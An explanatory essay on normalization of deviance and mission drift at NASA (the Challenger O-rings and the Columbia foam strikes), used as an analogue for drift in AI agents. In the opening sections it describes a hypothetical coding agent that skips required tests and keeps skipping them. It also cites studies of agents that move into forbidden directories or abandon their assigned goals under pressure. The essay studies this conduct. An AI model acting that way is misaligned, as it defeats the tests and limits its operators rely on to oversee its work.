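# Normalization of Deviance and Mission Drift in Human Organizations as Analogues for Drift in AI Agents

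## What is being compared

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people in an organization repeatedly accept a departure from a standard until they consider it normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had come back from earlier flights eroded by hot gas, which nobody had predicted. Engineers analysed the damage, made fixes and recommended flying again. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to view the seal problem as an acceptable risk, according to *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, winter 2025–26), for which Vaughan gave an interview.

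Suppose a company has an AI program that fixes bugs in its software. Its instructions require a full set of tests before any change goes live. The tests are slow, and one time the program skips them. Nothing breaks. The program reads the record of that fix before starting the next one, and it skips the tests again.

In both stories, a success replaced a safeguard. The same process may or may not be at work in both, and the question becomes more pressing as AI agents spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that their deployment increased sharply during 2025 and that their autonomy rose in parallel.

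### Loosened standards and changed purposes

Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), describes engineers and managers who developed a shared understanding of their situation that let them "carry on as if nothing were wrong" while they kept getting evidence of a problem. Each time they found damage, they first classed it as an increased risk, then analysed it, then redefined it as normal.

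Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, quotes a looser definition, in which people get so used to deviant behaviour that they stop seeing it as deviant, even though they "far exceed their own rules for the elementary safety". He quotes it in connection with a business jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored checklists and warning signs. The definition fits the pilots but doesn't quite fit NASA. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls going through the supposed rule violations in the official report on Challenger and finding that they followed NASA's rules. Even the waivers that had angered the investigators were signed documents, which NASA issued after an extra review. The engineers' sense of how much damage was acceptable had shifted, and no rulebook had to change. So "standard" has to cover settled expectations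 as well as written rules.

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization's actual aims away from its stated purpose. It is usually called mission creep when the aims expand. For example, a charity founded to house homeless people has drifted if it now mostly manages car parks. Adding a clinic and a lobbying office while still housing people would be mission creep. Mission drift differs from normalization of deviance, in which people tolerate more risk in pursuing an unchanged purpose. An organization's mission can drift without any decline in its safety standards.

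Mission drift can contribute to normalization of deviance. In *System Effects*, Vaughan traces how political and budget decisions outside NASA turned its purely technical culture into a "culture of production", in which cost and schedule counted alongside engineering. That change is at least close to mission drift, and it brought production pressure, where the push to meet schedules, budgets or output targets competes with safety. The engineers loosened their standard under that pressure.

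### What an AI agent reads

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

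In each turn of the loop, the model reads all the text in its context, which consists of its instructions, descriptions of the tools, documents it has fetched, and the history of its earlier actions. It then writes an action, such as a command to run a test. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and writes the next action. When the context outgrows the available space, the model can summarize it and continue from the summary. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later. A safety rule that hasn't come up for a while seems likely to be one of those details.

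Many agents also have persistent memory, meaning notes or records that they save in one run and read in later ones. The same technique works within a long run. A Claude model playing the video game Pokémon kept tallies, maps and notes on which attacks worked, and used them to continue after its context was cleared.

During a run the weights usually stay fixed. Nothing an agent does at step 10 alters the model that operates at step 1,000. If its behaviour changes anyway then, leaving aside chance and changes in the task or the tools, the cause has to lie in the text. An engineer who has signed off twenty damaged seals is in some sense a different engineer. A model that has skipped twenty tests is the same model with a different page in front of it. (Developers may later train the model on records of past runs, which does change the weights, but that is a slower and separate route.)

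Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term goal drift for an agent's tendency to depart, over a run, from the goal its instructions gave it. Although the name resembles mission drift, the term covers both loosened standards and changed purposes. They imagine a coding agent that may modify only certain files but gradually expands into forbidden directories. This is closer to a loosened standard than a changed goal, because the agent is still doing the same job but no longer keeps to its limits. Their experiments come closer to a change of purpose. Simulated fund managers instructed to cut emissions faced pressure to pursue profits, and vice versa.

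### Drift and ordinary error

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of skipping a required check at every step, regardless of what happened before. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one skip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1, and a skip is likely only because the run is long. Someone who watched the agent behave well for an hour and then saw it skip a check might still mistake this for drift.

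In drift, earlier departures make later ones likelier or larger. For likelihood, the condition is

P(departure now | earlier departures) > P(departure now | no earlier departures),

with the further requirement that the earlier departures *cause* the difference. The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. Imagine that half of all runs have a constant error rate of 1% and the other half, on harder tasks, a constant rate of 10%. After an error on the first step, the chance of an error on the second is about 9%; after a clean first step, about 5%. No error has caused any other. The first one merely indicates which sort of run it is. The way around this is to plant errors in the context of otherwise identical runs and see whether the model then makes more of its own. If it does, that is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

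Context length is another confounder. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. An agent that loses track of a rule after 100,000 tokens of other material will get worse over time, but its earlier departures from the rule didn't cause the decline.

In the fund-manager experiments, the final score alone does not show whether an agent drifted gradually. Arike and colleagues measure the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal, then subtract the share under pressure from the share in a run without pressure. If the shares are 60% with pressure and 80% without, the score is 0.2. With equal budgets each quarter, an agent that invested 60% in line with its goal every time would get the same final score as one that began at 80% and slid steadily to 40%. This is presumably why the paper plots the score over time.

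### The four-part test

Vaughan's definition becomes checkable with one further detail from Vaughan's reconstruction of the seal decisions. The first decision to accept damage set a quantitative engineering standard. Once a successful flight had followed, that decision became a precedent for flying with damage again. Engineers were now comparing new damage with what they had already accepted, when the original expectation had been no damage at all. A case counts as normalization, then, if it meets four conditions:

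1. A standard existed.
2. Someone (or some AI agent) noticed a departure from it.
3. They accepted the departure.
4. The accepted level became the standard for the next decision.

A manager who grants one exception but judges the next request against the old rule has accepted a departure without normalizing it. An agent that departs from a rule because its summary left the rule out has a different problem, since it does not notice the departure.

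For this comparison, behaviour is enough to judge whether a language model notices or accepts a deviation. If an agent mentions the required check in its written reasoning and goes ahead without it, conditions 2 and 3 hold. Arike and colleagues likewise study what their agents do and make no claims about internal states.

Meeting the four conditions doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Vaughan suggests that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is part of all change, and engineers who investigate an alarming noise, find it harmless and stop grounding aircraft for it would meet all four. Acceptance is dangerous when the evidence behind it is poor, and a safe outcome is often very poor evidence. A shuttle that fails once in 25 flights has a 0.96 probability of returning safely, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a probability of 0.999. A safe return therefore favours the safer shuttle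 by a factor of only 1.04. Even 24 safe launches in a row, the shuttle's record before Challenger, favour it by a factor of only about 2.6. Some of those flights were near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck, and people who count a near miss as a success will mistake a sign of danger for evidence of safety.

The same four conditions apply to each body of evidence below, to the accident investigations as much as to the AI experiments.

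### Who is drifting

Theories of delegation distinguish a principal, who assigns a task, from an agent, who carries it out, such as a patient and a surgeon or a legislature and a regulator. The principal can't see everything the other party does, and the two may not want the same things. Because "agent" also means an AI agent here, "delegate" is the safer word for the second party. An AI agent is the delegate of whoever set it to work, and that person is usually the delegate of a company. An AI agent can also be a principal when it assigns work to sub-agents. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of one or two thousand.

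Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to describe how division of labour and hierarchy hide a problem's seriousness from the people overseeing it, without anyone concealing it. An overseer who reads only a summary has to rely on that summary.

When a check has stopped happening, there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have drifted because its record of successful shortcuts made further shortcuts more likely. Its supervisors may have drifted even if the agent's behavior never changed. For example, an engineer who read every change line by line in January may approve them on sight by June because none has caused trouble. Or the company may have drifted, if managers who once held back a release over a failed safety test now ship with failures of that size, or if growth has displaced the company's original purpose. These explanations call for different remedies, since clearing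 the context might reset the agent but wouldn't make the engineer read changes again.

Only drift in the AI agent itself requires an analogy between unlike things. Supervisors and managers are people in organizations, so lessons from NASA apply to them fairly directly, with the usual caution about applying lessons from one workplace to another.

### What the analogy needs

Vaughan (2008) defines analogy as correspondence in some particulars between things that are otherwise unlike. Her own work shows how an analogy can mislead. She began studying the Challenger accident as another example of organizational misconduct, alongside corporate crime and police misconduct, because the reported rule violations seemed to fit. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that they weren't violations. She aims to explain each case on its own terms before looking for equivalent structures and processes,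 and she treats the differences as findings too.

An analogy needs more than shared features to support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might well be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. The similarities are real, but the argument lacks a connection between having a moon and having inhabitants. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally related, in the better-known case, to the feature one hopes to infer, and that there be no known essential difference between the cases. Paul Bartha's later account similarly requires an explicit connection in the known case and reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new one. Gentner (2025) credits Hesse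 with the idea that fruitful scientific analogies align corresponding parts, with causal relations on each side.

The analogy between drift in organizations and in AI agents requires a shared mechanism, because the same outcome can have different causes. Forgetting, bad instructions and deliberate sabotage can all lead to a skipped check. At NASA, success after an accepted departure from the standard raised the level of departure people would accept next time. An AI agent shares this mechanism if the record of a successful skip makes the next skip more likely or larger.

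Vaughan found that NASA's decisions repeated despite changes of personnel, so part of what sustained the drift must have been outside any one engineer's head, in precedents, charts and routines. An agent's action history and notes could play the same role. I therefore think the agent's fixed weights are a less decisive difference from human organizations than they seem, even though they mean that nobody grows accustomed to anything during a run.

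Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Benjamin Franklin, who predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, but had no causal account connecting them to this attraction. He offered the list as a reason to test the prediction, writing, "Let the experiment be made." The shuttle case gives about as much support for a claim about AI agents. It is a reason to test for a particular mechanism, and the tests have to be done on the agents themselves.

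## What the Challenger and Columbia investigations found

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases. Hot gas could escape wherever two cases met, so the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, sealed every joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup, and packed putty in front of them to shield them from the heat. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced how both organizations abandoned that expectation.

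### The O-rings, decision by decision

In 1977, before the shuttle's first flight, engineers pressurized a booster case with water and found that the joint opened, although the design analysis had predicted that it would close. The backup ring could then lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and wrote two memos of protest, which a branch chief signed. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

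In November 1980 NASA classed the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that it had a backup but that its complete failure could destroy the vehicle. A year later the second shuttle flight returned with a ring eroded 0.053 inches deep. Managers left the erosion out of the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall conceded Ray's point and dropped the R, so the joint no longer counted as having a backup. NASA's rules required one, so the joint needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed within a week of the next launch. Glynn Lunney, a senior shuttle manager who was involved in the waiver, told the Commission he had assumed that two seals would still work most of the time.

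Acceptable damage was first given a number after flight 41-B in February 1984, which returned with erosion in a field joint (where two cases met) and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Marshall recorded that the problem was no constraint on future launches, and headquarters approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The standard, which had allowed no contact with hot gas, now accepted 0.090 inches of damage, with a margin of about 5%.

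Part of the damage came from a test meant to catch leaks. After a joint was assembled, technicians pumped air between its two rings to check the seal. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them at ignition. As the test pressure went up, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from both organizations said they had known about this side effect. They had wanted to be certain that the seal worked, which is a defensible choice, so the history is not one of people cutting corners.

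In January 1985 flight 51-C launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest yet. Hot gas got past the main ring in two field joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the same thing might happen on the next flight, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". On flight 51-B in April, the main ring in one nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. The backup ring lost 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the maximum had applied only to rings that sealed. Engineers blamed the leak check, which had used only 100 pounds per square inch on that joint, and raised the pressure to 200.

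Mulloy also placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle in July 1985. It required him to address the problem at each review but did not ban launches, and he waived it for all six flights before Challenger's last. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the field joints had not received a constraint too. Answering off the cuff, Mulloy treated familiarity as a reason for less concern. He said that everyone had been seeing erosion of the main rings for some time, whereas erosion of a backup ring was new.

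| Event | What engineers found | What NASA then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Nothing yet | No hot gas on the rings |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Up to 0.090 inches of erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas past the main ring, heat on a backup | Some gas getting past, for a short time |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A main ring that never sealed, a backup eroded | Flight with a stronger leak check and a waiver each time |

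By December 1985, Thiokol was asking Marshall to "close" the problem, which would end the flight-by-flight tracking, although a task force was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger launched, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy said this was a clerical error.

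### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and that evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at the Marshall and Kennedy space centers. Roger Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F had lost it for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had still not regained it after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

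That number was the temperature of flight 51-C, which had the worst leakage past a field-joint ring that anyone had seen. It was not a design limit or a test result. The engineers who wanted to stop the launch were setting their limit at the worst condition they had already accepted. Boisjoly testified to the Presidential Commission that the "comfort basis of continuing to fly" had been a bench test, in which the ring kept contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds. But that comfort applied only under normal circumstances, which Boisjoly defined as "within the data base we had". Even the people who were most worried were letting past flights define what is normal, which meets the fourth condition of the four-part test, that the accepted level becomes the standard for the next decision.

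The NASA side objected. George Hardy of Marshall was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule. Someone pointed out that there had also been a leak on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when the others asked him to.

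The data to do so existed. The managers compared only the flights with damaged field joints, of which there had been seven, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and these showed no pattern. The undamaged flights reveal it. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be

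(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. (One of the warm flights counts as undamaged only because its boosters sank. Leaving it out barely changes the result.) Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis.

Thiokol's people left the call for what was meant to be five minutes and were gone for thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation against launching. Mason cited a test in which an O-ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

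Nobody told the top managers of the shuttle program about the O-ring concerns. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy discussed the booster recovery ships with one of them, Arnold Aldrich, but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died.

### Foam

The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold fuel and was covered in insulating foam. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's specifications allowed the tank to shed essentially no debris and required the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles to survive only trivial impacts. After the first flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Over the life of the program, orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, and foam was photographed coming off on 65 of the 79 flights for which pictures were available.

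Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge shaped by hand where the orbiter joined the tank. The ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to show it, or about 10%. NASA overlooked two of the seven until the Board asked for a review of the film.

NASA's response to foam loss loosened over twenty years. When the ramp first shed foam, in 1983, NASA logged an In-Flight Anomaly, a label that required the problem to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. Engineers closed the anomaly by repairing the tiles, without addressing the cause. Around 1990 managers began to treat foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance between flights. In 1992 they launched for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. Later that year a piece 26 inches long came off the ramp, and the orbiter returned with the largest area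 of tile damage in the program's history. One NASA office called the problem an "accepted risk" while another called it "not a safety-of-flight issue". These labels contradict each other, because an accepted risk is still a threat.

By 1993 managers were closing foam anomalies as "in-family", or within experience. After a flight in 1997 shed more foam than usual, NASA tested fixes over nine missions, then declared that shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", roughly the level before that flight. In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long broke off the ramp and hit one of the boosters. This time managers did not log the strike as an anomaly. They asked the tank project to find the cause and let the deadline slip past the next two launches.

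NASA's definition of "in-family" included performance outside the limits if NASA had seen it before and the program approved it, so the fourth condition was more or less part of NASA's written rules. Unlike the O-ring problem, the foam problem stayed roughly constant physically. A graph of foam strikes would have shown no drift, because the change was in how people classified them.

At the readiness review on October 31, 2002, the tank's project manager argued that foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the chance of another loss had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of *no* loss from the ramp at 99%. It had counted back only to the previous loss NASA knew of, 61 flights earlier, and had treated the left and right ramps alike, although nobody had ever seen the right one shed foam. One loss from 122 ramps (two per flight) is 0.8%, which is presumably how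 the office arrived at 99%. At the true rate of about 10% per flight, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's, was 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and foam struck its left wing 81.9 seconds later. Engineers who studied the film the next day saw that the strike was larger than any before it. They asked three times for pictures of the orbiter in space and got none. A computer model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the strike was far outside the model's test data, and the engineers judged that the damage would not go all the way through the tiles. As in 1986, managers wanted evidence that the shuttle was unsafe. Columbia broke up during reentry, and all seven astronauts died. NASA later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been conceivable if managers had recognized the damage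 within the first week.

### Why each step seemed reasonable

Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia board's staff, explains both histories with the same three layers. One layer is the information engineers had at the time. Every mission had anomalies on many parts, so an anomaly alone was not alarming. Many signals were mixed because a damaged flight would be followed by a better one. In October and November 1984, two flights in a row came back with clean rings, which suggested that the engineers had the problem under control. Other signals were weak because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them again. Thiokol described the weather before flight 51-C as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Some signals became routine. Once nozzle rings eroded on nearly every flight, erosion seemed to show that the machine was behaving as predicted.

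The layer above this is the culture of production. NASA stopped flying to fix plainly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It didn't stop for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, because analyzing them properly would have taken time and money that the schedule didn't allow. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. Meeting that deadline required ten launches in under sixteen months, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. Vaughan adds that a habit of following procedure made things worse, because people who had obeyed every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety.

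Structural secrecy is the third layer. NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the program they were supposed to check, and they could not run their own tests. Nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned them in many hours of testimony.

NASA's Flight Readiness Review should have caught these problems. Before each launch, the evidence went up through four levels: the contractor, Marshall, the program office in Houston, and headquarters. The reviews were adversarial and anyone could object, but objectors needed data, and the data came from the same project team that was arguing for the flight. Each level mostly saw the conclusions of the level below.

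Evidence also lost detail as it moved up through management. After flight 51-C, Marshall's managers heard an 18-page briefing that listed cold as a concern. Headquarters saw a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart described the damage as an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy," although NASA had officially stopped counting on that redundancy more than two years earlier. Part of the justification was the review for flight 41-C, which had also accepted damage. Similarly, during Columbia's flight, a 40-minute engineering briefing became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting.

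The tracking system had a similar flaw. According to the Presidential Commission, it carried forward only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights. Once a flight returned with damage, that damage became part of the data base, so the same damage on a later flight was not carried forward. Reviewers could do their job conscientiously without ever comparing a damaged ring with the original design.

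### Feynman on engines and software

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote a separate appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reports that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

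One of Feynman's examples is the "safety factor of three" that officials inferred from O-ring erosion on flight 51-C. The erosion had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and in a test the ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep. Feynman compares this to a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, in case of heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the *expected* load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for cracks. Until someone understands why the beam cracked, nothing guarantees that the next crack will stop at a third.

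NASA had a mathematical model that was supposed to supply the understanding. It assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat from the gas jet, an exponent that came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. The data points ranged from half to twice the values on the line, and that uncertainty alone made erosion of double the prediction quite possible. Doubling the 0.090-inch maximum gives 0.180 inches, which is more than a ring could lose and still seal in any of the tests the managers cited.

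Feynman's other example, from the shuttle's main engines, shows NASA loosening a rule in stages. NASA seems to have begun with a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) practice that allows a part to run for a given time only if two samples have each run twice as long without failing. The FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. The earliest cracks in the shuttle's fuel pumps appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. To follow the spirit of the rule, NASA should have set the limit at about half that, or less than 690 seconds, but it set the limit at 1,375.

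The argument for the new limit of 1,375 seconds was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that is 1,900, so 1,375 was conservative. Feynman finds three mistakes in it. The rule required two samples, and two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The factor of two had disappeared, since the new limit equaled the time at which a crack had been found. And nobody knew when that crack had begun, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds. Some people also defended the system by redefining failure as a blade that broke completely. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks were a maintenance problem. NASA later decided that foam was a maintenance problem too. Feynman grants that this may have been true of the blades, but he objects that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough.

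By contrast, Feynman saw no sign of "gradually fooling oneself while degrading standards" in the work on the shuttle's flight software, which ran to more than 250,000 lines of code and controlled almost all of the ascent and descent. Programmers checked each new line, then each module, then the complete system. An independent group with an adversarial attitude to the developers then tested the software as a customer would. An error at this stage counted as very serious even though the software had not yet flown, and people studied its cause to prevent a repeat. The group had found only about six such errors. Managers had nevertheless recently suggested cutting back the tests because they were expensive and the program was mature.

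The software group kept its standards even though it belonged to the same agency and faced the same schedule as the O-ring team, so production pressure alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the software group never used successful flights as evidence. It judged the software only by its test results, and a failure in testing did little harm and was hard to explain away. The people who decided what counted as a failure had not written the code. The O-ring team, by contrast, learned about its seals mainly by flying them. Still, Feynman's investigation of the software was short, and the good habits did not extend to the hardware next to it. Certain temperature sensors kept failing for 18 months, and NASA kept flying them until two failed at once and forced it to call off a launch.

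### Shared belief or overruling

Vaughan's explanation depends on people coming to believe that the damage was acceptable, but several of the engineers plainly did not believe this. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, opened a report on the seal task force with the word "HELP!", and later told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had a fix. On the night of the teleconference Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that power explains more than culture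 does. In his view, the engineers saw the danger and their superiors overruled them.

For the night of January 27 the objection seems right. Lund did not discover new facts about rubber during those thirty minutes. But the earlier years look different, and Boisjoly is the best witness. His July memo describes the accepted position until then as "to fly without fear of failure" while working on a better design, and says that flight 51-B had changed it. Thiokol's engineers had themselves produced the 0.090-inch limit and the analyses that called the damage acceptable. A manager's power to overrule is not much of an explanation for decisions that nobody at Thiokol was fighting. (At Marshall, Ray had been fighting since 1977, so the belief was never universal.)

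Vaughan criticizes the Commission for leaving out the power that managers held over engineers, and she counts hierarchy among the causes of both accidents. But she disagrees that particular people were the problem. After she gave a talk at NASA headquarters, two administrators pointed out that an engineer in each case had pressed hard and then backed down when managers resisted, and they asked why replacing those two engineers wasn't the solution. Vaughan argues against this kind of explanation by pointing out that the second accident followed the same course 17 years later with different people in charge.

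The foam history supports her on this. Before Columbia's last flight, there was no written record of engineers' worries comparable to Boisjoly's memos. Managers overruled engineers only once the shuttle was in orbit. In both cases, it seems that a shared belief formed over years and that managers used their authority to defend it once someone challenged it.

Her claim that NASA's people followed the rules is less well supported. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the program office in Houston, but the Presidential Commission found that the office apparently never heard of the one on the O-rings. During Columbia's sixteen-day flight, the mission's managers met five times, although program rules called for daily meetings. These violations probably didn't cause the drift, but they removed chances for an outsider to question it.

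### Hindsight and selection

Readers of these histories know which of the shuttle's many anomalies mattered, but the engineers did not know at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to correct for this hindsight by reconstructing how each foam strike had looked to the people who dealt with it, and Vaughan tried to do the same by describing signals as mixed, weak or routine. This correction can go too far, because some evidence of danger was available before each accident. Boisjoly's warning, the launch constraint and the temperature record all existed before Challenger's last launch, and the Commission concluded that the information headquarters received in August 1985 was enough to require a fix before the next flight. Before Columbia, the near burn-through on Atlantis in 1988 had shown what a strike could do, although a different kind of debris caused it.

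The harder problem is that people study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster. If organizations routinely accept deviations and usually avoid accidents, two disasters are weak evidence of how dangerous the practice is. Feynman's appendix partly addresses this, because he chose to examine the engines and the software to find out whether the boosters were typical. Challenger's engines had worked perfectly on its last flight, yet the rules for certifying them had slipped in much the same way. So loosened standards are not confined to the parts that cause accidents. But these cases can't show how often loosened standards lead to an accident. Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know less about organizations that began to loosen their standards and then reversed course.

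### Why it happened again

After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint. It moved control of the program to headquarters, put astronauts into management, created a safety office and reviewed its whole list of critical parts. It also transferred or retired the managers who had made the flawed decisions.

None of this affected how NASA treated foam strikes, which it had normalized from the start. Designers had always expected to replace damaged tiles between flights, so when the first flight came back with tile damage, it seemed obvious to treat it as a maintenance issue. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Aldrich even used foam strikes in his testimony to the Presidential Commission to illustrate how well the shuttle program managed risk.

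Several of the reforms were also weaker than they looked. The Commission had wanted the new safety office to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA. Instead, each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director and got their funding from the activities they oversaw. The shuttle's budget then lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA cut safety personnel and handed more of the work to contractors. The shuttle flew 87 missions without losing a crew between its return to flight and Columbia's last launch, which made the cuts seem reasonable.

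Vaughan puts much of the blame on the Commission's diagnosis. The Commission attributed the accident mainly to managers' decisions and failures to communicate, so NASA changed its managers and procedures. It did not count the White House and Congress, which set the budgets and goals, among the causes, and the pressure they created continued. Many people at NASA also believed that the agency had changed too much for the comparison with Challenger to apply.

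The Columbia board asked for an independent engineering authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It alone would grant waivers of technical standards and decide what counted as an anomaly. The software group already had something close to this. The board also wanted NASA to change its culture, and the agency's first step was to advertise for a contractor. It posted the request on December 16, 2003, with proposals due on January 6, and then extended the deadline by ten days. The winner had six months to produce data showing that the culture had changed, in time for the review that would clear the shuttle to fly again.

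## Models of how an accepted deviation becomes the new standard

NASA loosened its standards for the O-rings and later, with different people in charge, for the foam. Researchers have proposed several models of how organizations come to do this. Most of the models rely partly on how people learn from success, so it helps to know how much people can learn from a run of successes.

### What 24 safe flights can show

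Suppose a shuttle has the same chance *p* of being lost on every flight, and one flight has no effect on the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the largest risk that the record leaves plausible, set this to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

The 95% upper bound on the loss rate was still about 11.7% per flight. NASA had declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. The same calculation for four safe flights gives an upper bound of 53%.

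The record is also weak evidence in the dispute between NASA's engineers (1 in 100) and its managers (1 in 100,000). The chance of 24 safe flights was about 0.79 (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and almost exactly 1 if the managers were, so the record was only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should then have given the managers' estimate a 56% chance of being the right one. It would take about 300 safe flights to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000.

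Feynman points out that the managers used history selectively. They cited their "historically" high rate of success but rejected the record of earlier rockets because those had carried no crew. Those rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature solid rocket. The shuttle had two, so its risk would be about 1 in 25 per flight. Even at that rate, it would have a 38% chance of completing 24 flights in a row safely.

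A long run without accidents is weak evidence of safety, partly because a missing safeguard doesn't cause an accident by itself. *Hazardous states and accidents* explains that an accident requires both a system in a hazardous state and unfavourable outside conditions. If a missing safeguard leaves the system in a hazardous state on every flight, but the conditions that expose its absence occur on only one flight in 50, there is a 62% chance that 24 flights pass without an accident.

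### The temperature record

All of this assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's last launch was far colder than any of them.

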